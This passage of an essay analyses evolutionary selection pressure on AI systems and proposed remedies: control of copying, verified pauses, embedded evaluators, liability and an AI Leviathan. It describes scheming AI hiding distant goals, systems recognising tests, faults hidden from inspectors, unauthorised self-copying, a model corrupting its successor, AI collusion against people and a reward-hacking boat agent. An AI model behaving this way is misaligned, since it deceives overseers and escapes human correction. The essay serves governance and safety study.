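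Motives may also change after training. The follow-up to the behavioral selection model acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. It compares this to people, whose motives come partly from evolution and to a large extent from culture. AI systems with lasting memories that communicate with each other might develop something like culture. Redwood Research suspects that long-term goals would tend to prevail over a desire for immediate reward, because a system that cares only about its current reward has little reason to pass that desire on.

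However, training might also erase a long-term goal before the system can reflect on it. A schemer's distant goal has no effect on its behaviour while it is being careful, so training does nothing to preserve the goal. Redwood Research thinks the goal might fade and leave a system that wants influence for its own sake. Shulman's strategy has the same weakness, because postponed kindness also has no effect on an AI's behaviour in the meantime. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing the goal, it would survive 100 generations only about 37% of the time. An AI that helps people a little throughout is at a slight disadvantage, but its developers can see whether it still helps people and select for that.

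## What could weaken the pressure?

Selection can favour helpful AI only if people can tell which systems are helpful and can decide which ones multiply. Some proposals for weakening the pressure towards selfishness would improve people's judgement, others would keep people in control of which systems multiply, and a third group would slow or end the competition that encourages hasty judgements. Hendrycks discusses remedies in the last part of his 2023 paper and finds flaws in all of them. He still recommends combining them because their flaws differ, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

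Layering several safety checks works only if the checks have different weaknesses. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous systems would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. But if a single skill, such as recognising a test, gets a system past all three, they miss close to 10%. Selection makes this worse over generations, because systems that pass every check become more common.

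### Changing what counts as success

Developers train an AI to raise a score, and a careless choice of score can reward the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, expecting it to finish quickly. Instead it circled, hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and it scored higher than agents that followed the course.

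Even a score without such loopholes can leave out something people value, so Hendrycks suggests a *moral parliament*. The AI simulates a debate among delegates for different moral theories, and each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarian delegates wanted to replace people with more efficient digital minds, Kantian delegates would refuse. The two groups might then agree to keep people alive and make sure their lives go well.

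A parliament settles what an AI should aim for, but not whether an AI with those aims would survive competition. Hendrycks himself fears *fitness convergence*, in which AI systems that can rewrite their own values outcompete all others by valuing only their own spread. Shulman's Eudaimonians are a partial answer to this, because they lost almost nothing by postponing what they cared about. Developers could also prevent AI systems from accessing their own weights, but this helps only while developers remain in control.

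Developers can't use scores to reward a trait they never see, so Hendrycks also proposes safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate program that examines each action an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Unlike a test, it keeps working after release, so it could stop an agent that had only pretended to behave well or one that developed selfish plans later.

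But if developers keep improving the agent and leave the conscience unchanged, they will tend to favour agents whose profitable but harmful actions the conscience fails to recognise. Developers can update the conscience too, though a company racing its competitors may be tempted to make it more permissive instead.

Hendrycks also wants researchers to inspect neural networks for deception and harmful plans, partly by using other neural networks. How much this helps depends on what developers do when an inspection finds a fault. Suppose each attempt to repair a faulty system has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the inspectors and a 60% chance of changing nothing. If developers keep trying until each system passes, a quarter of these systems will still have the fault. Developers could use a second kind of inspection only to decide whether to release a system,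 not to train it. But each time they retrain a system because it failed this inspection, the inspection becomes a little less trustworthy.

### Keeping control of copying

Müller and colleagues propose that people control AI replication and treat variants of a model as genetic material. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They want complete control because selection under partial control favours AI systems that escape it.

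*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving robots, describes how such control might work for physical machines. Robots would reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit how many it made each day, test them before release and stop production in an emergency. Software is harder to confine because copying a file doesn't require a factory. But the copy can't run without chips, so whoever controls the chips can limit how many copies run at once.

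Under an international agreement, inspectors could check how people use any collection of AI chips above an agreed size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses the technology for this, but leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, accepts that inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously or keep chips switched off until remote monitoring is good enough.

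Counting chips also doesn't show what software they are running. A data centre permitted to run a customer-service agent could run an unapproved system on the same machines, so inspectors need records of software as well as hardware. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record where each agent's instructions, memories, tools and weight changes came from. Under their proposal, agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would test beforehand that agents shut down when told to.

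These rules make inheritance visible and restrict reproduction, but they rely on the developer's honesty and the agent's obedience. A developer can hide a model's origins by leaving them out of the record. Even honest developers may be careless, as the thin documentation of adapted models on Hugging Face suggests. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting flaws in other computers. A rule against acquiring cloud computers would not prevent this.

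Hendrycks would also withhold legal rights from AI for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. A right not to be deleted, for example, would protect even selfish systems. He wants developers to avoid building AI that can suffer, so that withholding rights wrongs no one, but developers may not be able to tell whether a system can suffer.

Open-weight models make absolute control impossible, because anyone can download them and remove any signature check, and nobody can recall the files. Governments could still forbid companies to publish more capable models, but then fewer people would have the best AI and independent research would be harder. For example, Van der Weijden and colleagues could test subliminal learning themselves because they could download the models.

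Control may not have to be perfect. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program escape and each leaves 0.8 successors on average. The lineage will die out, but only after producing about 4,000 more copies. If each new copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of being good enough at hiding to multiply, there is about a one-in-three chance that such a copy will appear before then. If better detection cuts the average to 0.4 successors, the lineage produces only about 670 more copies, and the chance falls to about 6%. If only ten copies had escaped, the chance would be below 1% in both cases.

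Müller and colleagues are right that barely adequate control is dangerous, but control with a comfortable margin could be enough. The margin would have to be much larger for AI systems that deliberately redesign themselves, because far more than one in 10,000 of their changes would be useful.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

A company will be reluctant to restrict copying or spend months on inspection if its rivals do neither. An agreement on pace would place the same safety burden on all of them. Companies would have to let someone check how much compute they use for training, how capable their unreleased models are and how much those models contribute to research. The company most likely to exceed the agreed pace is one that never signed, especially if it is behind. The agreement might also break competition law unless governments approved it.

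A pause in training would not stop all selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, selection among written instructions ruined the agents' accuracy even though the model never changed. If companies stopped training new models but customers kept copying the most profitable agents, selfish instructions could continue to spread. The main benefit of a pause would be time to build better tests and safeguards.

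To enforce a pause in AI development, states would have to catch a rival that secretly continued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, if only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as it closes the gap. The leader can use those 12 months to discover the breach and respond.

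But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a later breach would take less time to succeed. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret programme in any month. Their chance of catching it is about 72% within 12 months, but only about 45% within 5.7. To restore the 72% chance, they would need about a 20% chance each month, which would require more expensive and probably more intrusive inspections.

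In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If both sides also commit to safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These periods are all much shorter than the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which the United States and China observe from 2035 to 2040. The figures are illustrative, and a treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would presumably last longer.

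Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that better algorithms could undo a limit on compute. He lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. A small research team leaves far fewer traces than a data centre, so limits on research may be the easiest to evade.

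If verification fails, a country could slow down alone, but this can backfire. In Gan's model, some domestic rules make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk. They delay the leader mainly at the end of the race, when the follower can catch up and build very capable AI that is less safe.

### Putting outsiders inside companies

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still happens inside the companies. Outside evaluators could tell rivals whether a company is keeping an agreement and notice traits in its AI systems that its own staff have missed or prefer to ignore.

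Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need to be present inside AI companies during development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, says nobody could have caught the Hugging Face intrusion by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier. A model in use inside a company might also try to corrupt its successor, which would be a direct way for a selfish trait to spread.

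Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish. It can black out passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. The evaluators don't see customer data or privileged discussions with lawyers, and usually can't see how the models are designed.

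Two months after copying Anthropic's promise, OpenAI had adopted only part of the practice, and its arrangement with four organisations is more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. A critic said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the scheme falls short of what Altman promised in September.

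Competition also affects evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Even under these sensible conditions, a company that chooses its own evaluators can prefer lenient ones. If strict evaluators lose 30% of their contracts each year and lenient ones lose 10%, after five years the strict ones will have about 17% of their contracts left and the lenient ones about 59%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators to companies.

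Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even a scheme with a strict evaluator "may not amount to much" if the company ignores the findings.

### Ending competition

An agreement does little to stop a defector who is too strong to punish. Hendrycks therefore proposes an *AI Leviathan*, a group of AI systems that cooperate, with people's help, to restrain any system that tries to seize power. He takes the name from Thomas Hobbes and the mechanism from Boehm's work on early human societies. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the rest, but early humans had weapons, so weaker individuals could band together against a would-be tyrant.

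Such a group works only while no member is stronger than the rest combined. Hendrycks worries that power may be as unevenly distributed among AI systems as wealth is among people. Copying could make the distribution more uneven than it looks. If copies of one company's model make up 60% of all running agents and act together, the other agents can't restrain them.

The members could also collude against people. Hendrycks suggests designing AI systems that can't function properly unless people are doing well, but he expects evolution to eventually favor AI that doesn't need people, because it would be more efficient. He hopes the dependence would last long enough for people to work out a better arrangement.

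In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that evolution left to itself might go on producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of being succeed. That would require a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but thinks a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

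Bostrom's argument is convincing if a single defector could undo everyone else's restraint, but weaker if defectors gain only a little or others can contain the damage. For example, a policy of hunting down escaped AI could still work without the cooperation of a few countries if the others had capacity to spare.

An authority strong enough to stop every rival could also stop anyone from replacing it. Selection would continue inside it, as officials, departments and AI systems competed for budgets and influence. Hendrycks gives a mild example of internal conflict from 2010, when one American government agency urged people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less of the fat in it. He adds that departments have an incentive to make the rest of an organisation depend on them. An AI that helped run the authority could become hard to remove if the authority came to depend on it.

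A narrower authority would reduce both dangers. For instance, it could control only large training runs and self-copying agents, with independent courts and governments overseeing it. It would have less power to steer evolution, but people could correct it more easily. That seems a good trade-off as long as nobody knows exactly which traits to select for.

### Making trustworthiness pay

People could also keep the competition but reward trustworthy systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, rewards made helpfulness spread if people targeted them accurately enough. But buyers may instead pay for systems that only appear trustworthy.

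Suppose being trustworthy costs a supplier 10, while faking it costs 2, and buyers pay an extra 15 for any system that looks trustworthy. An honest supplier gains 5 and a faker gains 13. Paying more does not help if both of them keep the money. But if a faker loses the extra payment when buyers catch it, honesty does better on average when

dB > c − k

Here *d* is the chance of catching a faker, *B* the extra payment, *c* the cost of being trustworthy and *k* the cost of faking it. With a payment of 15, being trustworthy is the better strategy if buyers catch more than 53% of fakers. With a payment of 30, they need to catch only 27%. Generous rewards therefore select for trustworthiness if fakers are likely enough to lose them; otherwise, they select for appearing trustworthy.

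Announced tests are a poor way to catch a system that can recognise them. Checking a random sample of finished work is better, because the system can't predict which jobs somebody will check. If an agent skips a required step on 10% of legal documents, and a lawyer carefully redoes 20 chosen at random, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one where it skipped the step.

Customers have little reason to check whether an AI harms strangers, so companies need some other reason to prevent that harm. Liability gives them one by making them pay for the damage their AI causes, if a court can trace the damage to them and they have enough money. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1% chance of causing damage of 10,000. The expected damage is 100, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 1, and it would refuse to spend 5 on a precaution that removed the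 risk.

Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, because an insurer that had to pay for the damage would charge less for safer systems. But insurers set prices from records of past failures, and AI has a short record. Copies of one model may also fail together, causing thousands of claims at once. Until insurers know more, they will have to rely on certificates and test scores, and companies will learn to do well on those.

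Hendrycks recommends regulating AI as governments regulate aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. But he notes that aviation's rules followed fatal accidents, and he wants rules for AI in place before accidents happen. Because cheating is easier to hide than a plane crash, AI regulators would also need companies to keep records of what their agents do, and would need the power to withdraw every copy of a model that cheats.
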